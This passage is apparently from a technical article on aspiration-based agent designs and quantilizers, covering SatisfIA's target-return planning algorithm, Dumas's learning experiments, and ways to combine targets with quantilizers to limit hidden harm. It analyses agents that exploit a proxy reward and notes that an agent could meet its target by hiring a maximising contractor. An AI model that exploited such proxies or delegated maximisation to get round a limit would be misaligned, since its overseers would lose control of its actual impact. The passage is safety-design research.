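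The relationship is linear only when actions affect the reward but not the next state. In other cases, the designer knows only that an agent with λ below 1 isn't quite maximising. Dumas points out that it may still come close enough to try to exploit the reward.

A fixed λ also adds needless randomness. An agent that can take two apples or none on each of two days, and aims for two in total, could take two on one day and none on the other. But with the same λ on both days, it has to toss a coin each day, and half the time it ends up with none or four.

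### Passing the target on

The designer would rather set the total return and have the agent work out what to aim for at each step. The obvious method, which Dumas calls a hard update, is to subtract each reward from the target as it arrives. Dumas shows how this fails with an agent whose target is 10 points. Half the time, its first action brings 15 points, and it can't give any back. The other half, its first action brings 1 point, so it collects 9 more and stops at 10. Its average is 12.5. To average 10, it would have to stop at 5 in the second case, but a hard update doesn't account for what would have happened in the first.

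Heitzig later developed a planning algorithm that does take account of it. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* presents the algorithm on behalf of SatisfIA, a volunteer project he leads. The agent starts with a model of its environment that gives the probability of each next state. The model has finitely many states, the agent can never return to a state it has left, and later rewards are not discounted.

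Before acting, the agent computes a **feasibility interval** for every state and every action, from the lowest to the highest expected return still attainable. It finds both ends by working backwards from the final states, as a maximizer does for the upper end. It never has to compare complete policies, which is why it avoids the step that makes quantilizing a whole policy take so much computation.

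At each step, the agent then does the following:

1. Give each action its own target. If the current target lies inside the action's feasibility interval, use it unchanged. Otherwise use the nearest end of the interval. (This is called clipping.)
2. Pick an under-achieving action, whose target is at or below the current one, and an over-achieving action, whose target is at or above it.
3. Choose the over-achieving action with probability p = (ℵ − ℵ₋)/(ℵ₊ − ℵ₋), where ℵ₋ and ℵ₊ are the targets of the two actions. Otherwise choose the under-achieving one. If the two targets are equal, any p will do.
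4. Take the chosen action and observe the next state.
5. Rescale the target. If the action's target lay a fraction λ of the way up the action's interval, the new target lies the same fraction of the way up the next state's interval.

The algorithm does not specify which two actions to pick in step 2. Suitable actions always exist, because some action can reach the top of the state's interval and some action can reach the bottom.

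### Shopping for apples

SatisfIA's example is a household robot that can go out to buy apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport. Walking always gets it there before closing time, and public transport does so with probability 2/3. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples.

The market's feasibility interval is therefore 3 to 6, and walking has the same interval. Public transport's interval is 2 to 4, because the robot arrives only two times in three. Suppose the target is 2.5 apples.

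| Action | Feasibility interval | Target after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If the robot picks staying at home and walking as its two candidates, it walks with probability p = 2.5/3 = 5/6. When it walks, it arrives at the market with a target of 3, so it buys one pack. Its average return is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

If it picks staying at home and public transport, p is 1, because public transport alone can meet the target. The target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It then buys two packs one time in four and one pack otherwise. If it arrives too late, it comes home with nothing. The average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, the original target.

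Both plans meet the target of 2.5 apples on average but never exactly, and the results vary more under the plan with public transport. Under the walking plan, the agent brings home three apples or none. Under the plan with public transport, it brings home none a third of the time, three half the time and six a sixth of the time.

This may not matter to a household that shops every week. If it eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve, it can set the target at 21 + (5 − x), where x is its current stock. A week with too few apples then raises the next target. Hitting the target on average is less useful for a job that happens once, or one where a bad result can't be made up later.

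### Why the average comes out right

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. In a final state, the only feasible target is zero, and the agent meets it. Suppose the agent meets any feasible target in all later states.

If an action's target lies a fraction λ of the way up the action's interval, the agent sets its new target the same fraction of the way up the next state's interval, whichever state that is. Each end of the action's interval is the expected reward plus the average of the corresponding ends of the possible next states' intervals. The expected reward plus the average new target is therefore also λ of the way up the action's interval, so it equals the action's target.

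The agent chose p so that the targets of its two candidate actions average to the current target. It therefore meets the current target too, and the same argument applies to the step before. The update has no explicit reward term because the intervals already include the rewards.

The result holds exactly when the target is feasible at the start and the model's probabilities are correct. If public transport really reached the market only half the time, the second plan would yield 1.875 apples on average, and the algorithm would not correct the shortfall within that trip.

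### Extreme behaviour with the right average

Requiring an agent to meet a target return on average restricts its behaviour very little. The agent could toss a weighted coin once and, depending on the result, either maximise or minimise its return for the rest of the episode. With the right weights, this meets any feasible target.

SatisfIA's example is an agent that has to restore the climate to its pre-industrial state, as measured by the global mean temperature. An agent that chose at random between the two most extreme temperatures would cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. Suppose it could produce any temperature from −50 °C to 450 °C and had a target of 14 °C. It would choose 450 °C with a probability of 12.8 per cent and −50 °C otherwise, which gives an expected temperature of exactly 14 °C.

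Tossing the coin afresh at every step might keep the total away from the extremes, but each individual action would still be extreme. The planning algorithm can instead pick moderate actions that keep the target within reach. Clipping makes this less reliable. If the top of an action's interval is below the current target, clipping sets the action's target to the top of that interval, and an agent that takes the action must maximise from then on. One remedy is to compute the intervals from two moderate policies instead of a maximiser and a minimiser. The ends of the intervals are then moderate too, but the range of targets is narrower.

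In the five-action running example, the harm an agent does depends on which actions it mixes to reach its target. Suppose the target is 6.5, the average score of the 0.1-quantilizer. An agent that mixes actions D and E takes E 10 per cent of the time, just as the quantilizer does. An agent that mixes A and E has to take E 29 per cent of the time. If E carries 100 points of hidden harm, the first agent's net value is −3.5 and the second's is about −22, although both meet the target exactly. With a target of 5, an agent could take D every time and avoid E, but the target alone doesn't require it to.

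Targets do have an advantage over quantilizers when an exploit's score is enormous. If E scored 20 million instead of 20, an agent that mixed it with action D would need to choose E only about once in 13 million choices to average 6.5, while the quantilizer would still choose it one time in ten. Choosing E less often helps only if the hidden harm doesn't grow in proportion to the score.

### Using the freedom that a target leaves

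Usually only one policy, or very few, maximise a given return, whereas many meet a target. SatisfIA aims to use that freedom to select safer behaviour. A designer can increase this freedom by replacing the single target number with an interval, such as 19 to 23 apples. The algorithm then passes intervals from step to step, and a similar proof shows that the expected return falls within the original interval. If the interval's upper end is the highest attainable return, the agent becomes a kind of satisficer.

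Writing a rule that picks moderate actions is surprisingly hard. SatisfIA tried several on an agent that must bring home fourteen apples within a week and can harvest or eat at most six a day, so harvesting two a day would be enough.

- One rule keeps the target near the middle of the feasibility interval, so that the agent never has to do something extreme later. The agent harvests six apples on each of the first two days and then two on the third.
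- Another keeps each day's harvest as small as it can. The agent does nothing for four days, takes two apples on the fifth, and has to harvest six on each of the last two.
- Adding the two measures together gives six apples on the first day, then four, two and one, with the last apple left partly to chance.

All three rules involve at least one day at the maximum. SatisfIA attributes this to the rules looking only one step ahead, and proposes measures that take later actions into account. One of these is the **disordering potential**, the greatest unpredictability that the agent could cause from a given state. The aim is to keep the agent out of states from which a malfunction could do a lot of damage.

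Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, show how to compute it by working backwards. If H(s, a) is the potential after taking action a in state s, then

H(s) = ln Σ exp(H(s, a))

where the sum covers all available actions. An agent with ten actions at each of five steps, all leading predictably to different states, has a potential of ln(10⁵), or 11.5 nats. With two actions per step it has 3.5. The measure takes no account of whether the possible futures are good or bad, however. A single button that reliably causes a disaster adds very little to it.

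SatisfIA advises against strictly minimising any of these measures, because a combined safety score would probably be another imperfect proxy. It prefers to make safer-looking actions more likely while keeping a good deal of randomness. This is sensible, but it means the proof covers reaching the target, not the safety of the actions used to reach it.

### Learning to hit a target

Dumas had tried to build aspiration-based agents that learn by trial and error, without a model of the environment. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the work as a final-year bachelor's internship, and the experiments were correspondingly small. He adapted deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate Q-values, and tested them on three tasks:

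- In the **bandit** task, the agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, each of which pays its own average reward plus random noise.
- In **boat racing**, a small grid version of the problem seen in CoastRunners, the agent gets 3 points for crossing an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point for any other move.
- In the **empty grid**, the agent must find its way to the opposite corner of a room. It gets a reward only on arrival, and a larger one if it arrives sooner.

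He scaled the rewards so that the best policy would earn 1, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

The local rule behaved as the theory suggested. Return rose linearly with λ in the bandit task and roughly with λ² in boat racing. In the empty grid, the rise also looked quadratic, but the results were noisy and return fell at λ = 1, where the agent should have done best. Ordinary deep Q-networks were also unstable on that task, so the local rule was not the only cause of the problem.

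Dumas then tested agents with a target for the whole episode. These agents rescaled their target at each step, much as the planning algorithm does, but had to learn the ends of the intervals from experience. Rescaling did worse than the hard update, even though the hard update has the known flaw. A mixture of the two worked well only when it was mostly the hard update.

Rescaling needs accurate Q-values, whereas maximising only needs Q-values that rank the actions correctly. Suppose two actions are worth 4 and 8, but the agent has learned values of 2 and 4. A maximiser still picks the better action. An agent with a target of 4 picks the same action, because its learned value is 4, but gets 8.

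Errors of this kind were common because the networks' initial estimates were too low. In the bandit task, the agent began each episode by choosing the arms with the highest rewards, whatever its target, and so collected too much reward. Later in training it learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of the episode, and its average return moved towards the target. A hard update works better with poor estimates, because an agent that has overshot can stop collecting reward if the task allows it. Rescaling also required three sets of estimates that depended on one another and on the agent's changing policy, which made training less stable.

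Towards the end of the internship, Dumas separated these parts. He trained two agents with the local rule, one with a low λ and the other with a higher λ, and used their Q-values as the ends of the intervals. The designer could then change the target without retraining. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and boat-racing tasks, both agents had settled on their final policies, but their Q-values were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as the hard update. This supports his explanation, since the extra training improved the estimates without changing the policies.

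The method still did poorly in the empty grid. Dumas suggests that the two agents learned about different parts of the room, since one lingered in the top left corner while the other headed for the exit. He did not have time to test this. He concludes that the method shows promise in bandit tasks but is too unstable to replace ordinary Q-learning. The tests measured only whether agents hit their targets, not whether aiming for a target reduces hidden harm.

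Heitzig turned to planning partly because of problems with the learning algorithms, and SatisfIA reports that planning worked much better. The closest existing design that learns is still the Decision Transformer, the network that generates actions to fit a requested return. SatisfIA deliberately differs from it because it wants people to write the decision rule by hand, separate from the model of the world, so that they can prove things about the rule. This excludes an agent that consists of one large trained network.

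### Several targets at once

Most tasks are poorly described by a single number, so Dima, Heitzig and colleagues let the designer set limits on several quantities at once. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The limits can apply to quantities for which more isn't better. The agent must bring the expected totals of all these quantities into a region the designer has specified as acceptable.

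The attainable totals form an interval when there is one quantity, and a shape that may have a great many corners when there are several. Dima and colleagues replace that shape with a simpler one inside it, a triangle for two quantities or a tetrahedron for three. Each corner of the simpler shape gives the expected totals of one reference policy. With one quantity, the two reference policies can be the ones that minimize and maximize its expected total.

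Suppose three reference policies for a shopping trip yield 0 apples for €0, 10 apples for €5 and 10 apples for €20. Mixing them in proportions of 50, 30 and 20 per cent gives 5 apples for €5.50 on average. If that point is the target for an action, the agent then applies the same proportions to the corners of the next state's triangle. This is equivalent to keeping the same fraction of an interval.

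When the target is a region instead of a point, the agent moves the region and shrinks it until it fits into the new triangle. To choose an action, it proceeds as follows:

1. Choose one candidate action freely from all those available.
2. For each corner of the current triangle, choose another candidate that can move the expected totals towards that corner.
3. Move and shrink the target region to fit each candidate.
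4. Find probabilities for the candidates that keep the average inside the current region, giving the free choice as much probability as possible.
5. Draw one candidate at random with those probabilities.

The agent can apply its safety criteria when it makes the free choice, and the other candidates correct any drift away from the target. Smaller regions leave more room for the free choice now but less for later steps. Dima and colleagues suggest shrinking the region gradually to a single point at the end of the episode. As a side effect, an agent that starts as a satisficer, with no upper limit below the maximum, may acquire such a limit as its region shrinks.

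The computation at each step grows in proportion to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states. The computation needed beforehand grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, apart from a search for suitable reference policies. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long this search takes. In simulations with one to eight quantities, with 1,000 runs for each number, they had to try fewer than 2d + 1 policies on average, where d is the number of quantities, which means fewer than 17 for eight quantities.

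They illustrate the method with a single run on a grid of 25 tiles, in which the final target was still inside the original region after ten moves. Like the 2023 experiments, this run doesn't test what happens when the designer's measures leave something out.

The method can also limit the probability of specific events. A designer could require at least a 95 per cent chance that a parcel arrives and at most a 1 per cent chance that it breaks. If the model is right, the agent will respect both limits. But unlike a quantilizer's bound, this guarantee doesn't cover unforeseen harms, because the designer has to name each event and the model has to predict it.

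An agent with a target can also get someone else to maximise. An agent asked for twenty apples could hire a contractor who picks as many as possible, and still meet its target by keeping twenty. The SatisfIA project acknowledges that a full ban on maximising would also have to forbid causing other agents to maximise, but treats that problem as out of scope.

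## Combining a target return with a quantilizer

A target return specifies how much an agent should achieve but still lets it use extreme means. A quantilizer stays close to what people do, but its designers have to choose q without knowing how much selection the task needs. Dumas suggested in 2023 that aspiration-based algorithms might perform better when combined with quantilizers, though he did not work out how to combine them.

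Dima and colleagues come closest to a method for combining a target return with a quantilizer. Their algorithm accepts any procedure for picking candidate actions, including a random one. They note that picking at random resembles quantilizing, because if many actions would work, a random one is unlikely to be among the few harmful ones. They also suggest favouring actions that resemble a default policy, which the agent could learn by watching people.

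Quantilization is not a special case of the algorithm, but with a single quantity to control, a small change would produce it. The agent would rescale both ends of its target range at every step instead of shifting and shrinking the range. However, in the passage describing this change, quantilization means giving some probability to every attainable return above a threshold. This involves no human base distribution, so the changed algorithm would not gain the 1/q cap.

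No one seems to have published an implementation of a quantilizer with a target return, so the two designs below are illustrations. Both use the running example with a target of 3.0. As before, action E does 100 points of hidden harm and the other actions do none.

### Letting the target set q

In the first design, a person states the target and the agent works out q. An imitator averages 2.25, so the agent lowers q until the average reaches 3.0. Discarding action A completely would give q = 0.6 and an average of 3.08, which is slightly too high. The agent therefore keeps 0.025 of A's probability of 0.40:

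(20 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.025) / 0.625 = 3.0

With q = 0.625, the cost multiplier is 1.6. The agent takes E 1.6 per cent of the time, so its expected hidden cost is 1.6.

No policy can meet the target average of 3.0 with a multiplier below 1.6. By the optimality theorem, a policy with multiplier M scores no higher than the quantilizer with q = 1/M. If M is below 1.6, q is above 0.625, so the quantilizer keeps more of action A, whose score of 1 pulls the average below 3.0. Since the worst-case hidden cost is the multiplier times D's expected hidden cost, this design also has the best guarantee of any policy that averages 3.0.

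The same calculation gives the smallest multiplier for any other target. The last column below subtracts the worst-case hidden cost from the target, assuming that D's expected hidden cost is 1.

| Target | q | Multiplier | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.325 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| 6.5 | 0.1 | 10 | −3.5 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 33 | −23 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 100 | −80 |

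Above a target of about 4.6, the guarantee no longer rules out a net loss.

A quantilizer with a fixed q needs only the order of the scores, but this design also needs their sizes. Suppose the agent's estimates are all half the true values (Dumas found that his networks also underestimated). To reach an estimated average of 3.0, the agent would need a true average of 6.0, so it would set q to about 0.117 and its multiplier would be 8.6 instead of 1.6. When rewards are random, Everitt and colleagues have their agent revisit every state until its estimate is accurate to within a set margin. This works in a small grid but not for actions too dangerous to try.

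A score also sets the strength of their quantilizer, but it is a minimum for each state rather than an average. In the running example, a minimum of 3 would admit C, D and E. Sampling these in proportion to the distribution D gives an average of 4.17 and a multiplier of 3.3, about twice the multiplier needed for an average of 3.0.

### Drawing candidates from human behaviour

The second design keeps the aspiration-based algorithm and uses the distribution D to supply its candidates:

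1. Draw a lower candidate from D, counting only actions that score 3 or less.
2. Draw a higher candidate from D, counting only actions that score 3 or more.
3. Choose between them at random, with the odds that make the average score 3.0.

C scores exactly 3, so it can be either candidate. Whenever the agent draws C, it takes C, because C meets the target on its own.

| Lower candidate | Higher candidate | Chance of this draw | Chance of then taking the higher one |
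|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | 13.3% | 1 in 2 |
| A | E | 1.5% | 2 in 19 |
| B | D | 10.0% | 1 in 3 |
| B | E | 1.1% | 1 in 18 |
| C on either side or both | | 74.1% | The agent takes C |

The agent takes E about 0.2 per cent of the time, so its expected hidden cost is about 0.22, which is lower than the imitator's even though the agent's average score is higher. However, it takes C 74 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people, so its multiplier is about 3.7.

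The design is close to a rule that Dima and colleagues propose. They measure how far an action departs from the default policy by ln(p/D(a)), where p is a rough guess at how often the agent will take the action, and make each candidate exponentially less likely as this number grows. In a single decision, with the strength of the preference set to 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves probabilities proportional to D(a). In the running example, drawing one candidate this way from all the actions and balancing it with another from the other side of the target gives much the same result, with a multiplier of about 3.4 and a 0.26 per cent chance of E.

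The agent rarely takes E because people seldom choose it, so it is seldom a candidate, and because its score is so far above the target that a small chance of taking it is enough to offset the lower score of A or B.

The second design also has a cap that holds for any hidden cost. The agent can take only candidate actions. People score 3 or more 30 per cent of the time and 3 or less 90 per cent of the time, so the agent is at most 1/0.3 + 1/0.9, or about 4.4, times as likely as a person to take any given action. If people rarely reach the target, the first term makes this cap very large.

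### Which harms each design limits

An agent that mixed only A and E would also average 3.0, but it would take E 10.5 per cent of the time and have an expected hidden cost of about 10.5. Another agent could take C every time. The table below shows each agent's expected hidden cost when a single action causes all the harm. D's expected hidden cost is always 1.

| Harmful action | Target sets q | Candidates from D | Mix of A and E | Always C |
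|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.6 | 3.7 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1.6 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 0 |

The first design never exceeds 1.6, whichever action is harmful, and the same limit holds for any mixture of harms. The second does better if the harmful action is B, D or E, slightly worse if it is A, and much worse if it is C, which scores exactly the target. Designers who fear exploits with extremely high scores would prefer the second. But an ordinary action can also do hidden harm that is minor at the rate people take it and serious at four times that rate. For example, a trade can be harmless until most of the market makes it.

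The second design isn't the best possible compromise between the two. An agent that skips the best 1 per cent of D and samples from the next 47 per cent also averages 3.0, never takes E and has a multiplier of only 2.1. But its designers have to decide in advance how much of the top to skip. And if action D is the harmful one, the agent's expected hidden cost is 2.1, compared with 1.1 for the second design.

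The second design's advantage also disappears when only extreme actions exceed the target. With a target of 6.5, the agent always draws E as its higher candidate, because no other action exceeds the target. It ends up taking E 24 per cent of the time, while a 0.1-quantilizer reaches the same average by taking E 10 per cent of the time. Drawing candidates from human behaviour helps only if people have several ordinary ways of meeting or exceeding the target.

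### Two rounds with a total of 6.0

Suppose the agent makes the same kind of decision twice, and its scores should total 6.0 on average. The simplest method is to use q = 0.625 in both rounds. The average total is then exactly 6.0, but the multipliers compound to 1.6², or 2.56. Over ten rounds with a total target of 30, they would compound to about 110.

The agent could try to keep its total closer to 6.0 by subtracting the first score from the target and choosing a new q for the second round.

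| First action | Chance | Target for round two | q for round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 5 | 0.175 |
| B | 48% | 4 | 0.325 |
| C | 32% | 3 | 0.625 |
| D | 14.4% | 1 | None |
| E | 1.6% | −14 | None |

After action E, no policy can meet the remaining target, because every action scores at least 1. After action D, an agent could still reach a total of 6 by taking A, but no quantilizer averages less than the imitator's 2.25. If the agent imitates people after D or E, its total averages 6.44. Even if it always took A after D or E, the average would be 6.24. The update also weakens the guarantee, because the agent selects harder after a low first score, which raises the multiplier on a pair such as B then C to 4.9.

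Quantilizing the pair as a single choice avoids both problems. The agent ranks all pairs by their total and samples from the best 53 per cent, which gives an average of exactly 6.0 and a multiplier of 1.89. By the same argument as before, no other policy with that average has a smaller multiplier. But if the harm adds up over the rounds, for example if E does 100 points of harm each time, using q = 0.625 in each round gives a lower expected harm (3.2 compared with 3.8), because the best pairs include every pair that contains an E.

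The second design can carry its target from one round to the next as the planning algorithm does, by working out which totals remain attainable after each action. Taking E first would bring the total to at least 21, while every other first action still allows a total of exactly 6, so the algorithm gives E no probability in the first round. The agent otherwise imitates people in that round. In the second round, it draws its candidates using a target of 5, 4, 3 or 1, depending on its first action.

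The agent's total averages exactly 6.0, and it takes E in about 1.05 per cent of episodes, roughly half as often as people do over two rounds. The largest multiplier, about 10, is on A followed by D. People produce that sequence in 3.6 per cent of episodes and the agent in 37 per cent, because D exactly makes up for a poor first round. A harm that arises only from that sequence would be about ten times as common with the agent as with people.

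### Who sets the target

A person who runs a household knows how many apples it eats in a week, but probably doesn't know what q should be. Choosing q directly requires either an estimate of D's expected hidden cost or examples with known true utility. Gillen's method and the HedgeTune algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues both need such examples. To set a target, the person judges how much is enough instead of making these measurements.

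That judgement contains no information about risk. Someone who asks for an average of 5 instead of 3 raises the multiplier from 1.6 to 5.7, perhaps without knowing it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a similar problem in tasks where an agent must find an option whose average reward exceeds a set level. If only the best option exceeds that level, satisficing is the same as optimising. In the running example, a target of 20 likewise turns the quantilizer into a maximizer.

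As a safeguard, the user can set the target while the designers set a minimum q. If the designers allow a multiplier of at most 5, the agent can average no more than 4.75. When a user sets a target of 5, the agent can report that it is out of reach and ask for a lower one. The designers also have a reason to compute q before the agent acts, because an unexpectedly small value means people rarely achieve what the user is asking for.

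The limit should not be easy to change. A commenter on Gillen's post worried that people would be tempted to lower q a little at a time. The same temptation applies to raising a target, and it may be even stronger there because asking for slightly more output doesn't look like changing a safety setting.

### Targets below what people already achieve

A quantilizer can only raise the average score above D's. If the target is 2.0 and the imitator averages 2.25, no q will bring the average down to the target. An agent that imitates people will overshoot, which may not matter if the extra score is harmless.

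If it does matter, the agent can discard the best-scoring actions instead of the worst. To average 2.0, it drops the top 3.3 per cent of the distribution D, which removes action E and about a quarter of action D's probability. The multiplier is only 1.03, and the earlier proof, with the ranking reversed, shows that no policy with this average has a smaller multiplier.

An exploit can also raise D's average above the target. If E scored 95, the imitator would average exactly 3.0, so the agent would appear to meet its target without any selection, although almost a third of that average would come from E. If E scored more than 95, the first design would have no valid q. The second design would still work, and it would take E less often as E's score rose.

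The first design makes sense only if a higher score is better, at least up to the target. SatisfIA prefers goals that keep a quantity within a range, such as holding global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's GDP. A quantilizer that ranked climate policies by the temperature they produced would discard the coolest outcomes and keep all the hottest, even if the average temperature was right.

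For such goals, designers could rank actions by how close they come to the target. In the running example, E would rank last, and any q of 0.99 or less would exclude it. The usual cap of 1/q would still apply, but the agent would no longer be sure to average 3.0. With q = 0.5, it would take C 40 per cent of the time and B the rest, for an average of 2.4. To average 3.0, it would need a q of 0.2, at which it would always take C.

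### Testing the combination

Earlier experiments tested only parts of these designs. Carey tested quantilizers with human recordings and a hidden cost but no targets, while Dumas tested targets without either. Dima and colleagues have published Python code for their planning algorithm, so the second design would be fairly easy to try on a small problem by changing how the program draws its candidates. In their preliminary experiments, reinforcement learning seemed able to supply the values the algorithm needs when there is only one quantity to control.

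A useful test would need an environment with a hidden harm that the experimenters know about and a base distribution D that they can measure. They could then check whether the agent hits its target, how much hidden harm it does, and how much more often it takes each action than people do. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* uses regret to compare satisficing and optimising methods on one scale. For an agent with a target, regret measured on the proxy would count every point forgone above the target as a loss, including points that only an exploit could have earned.
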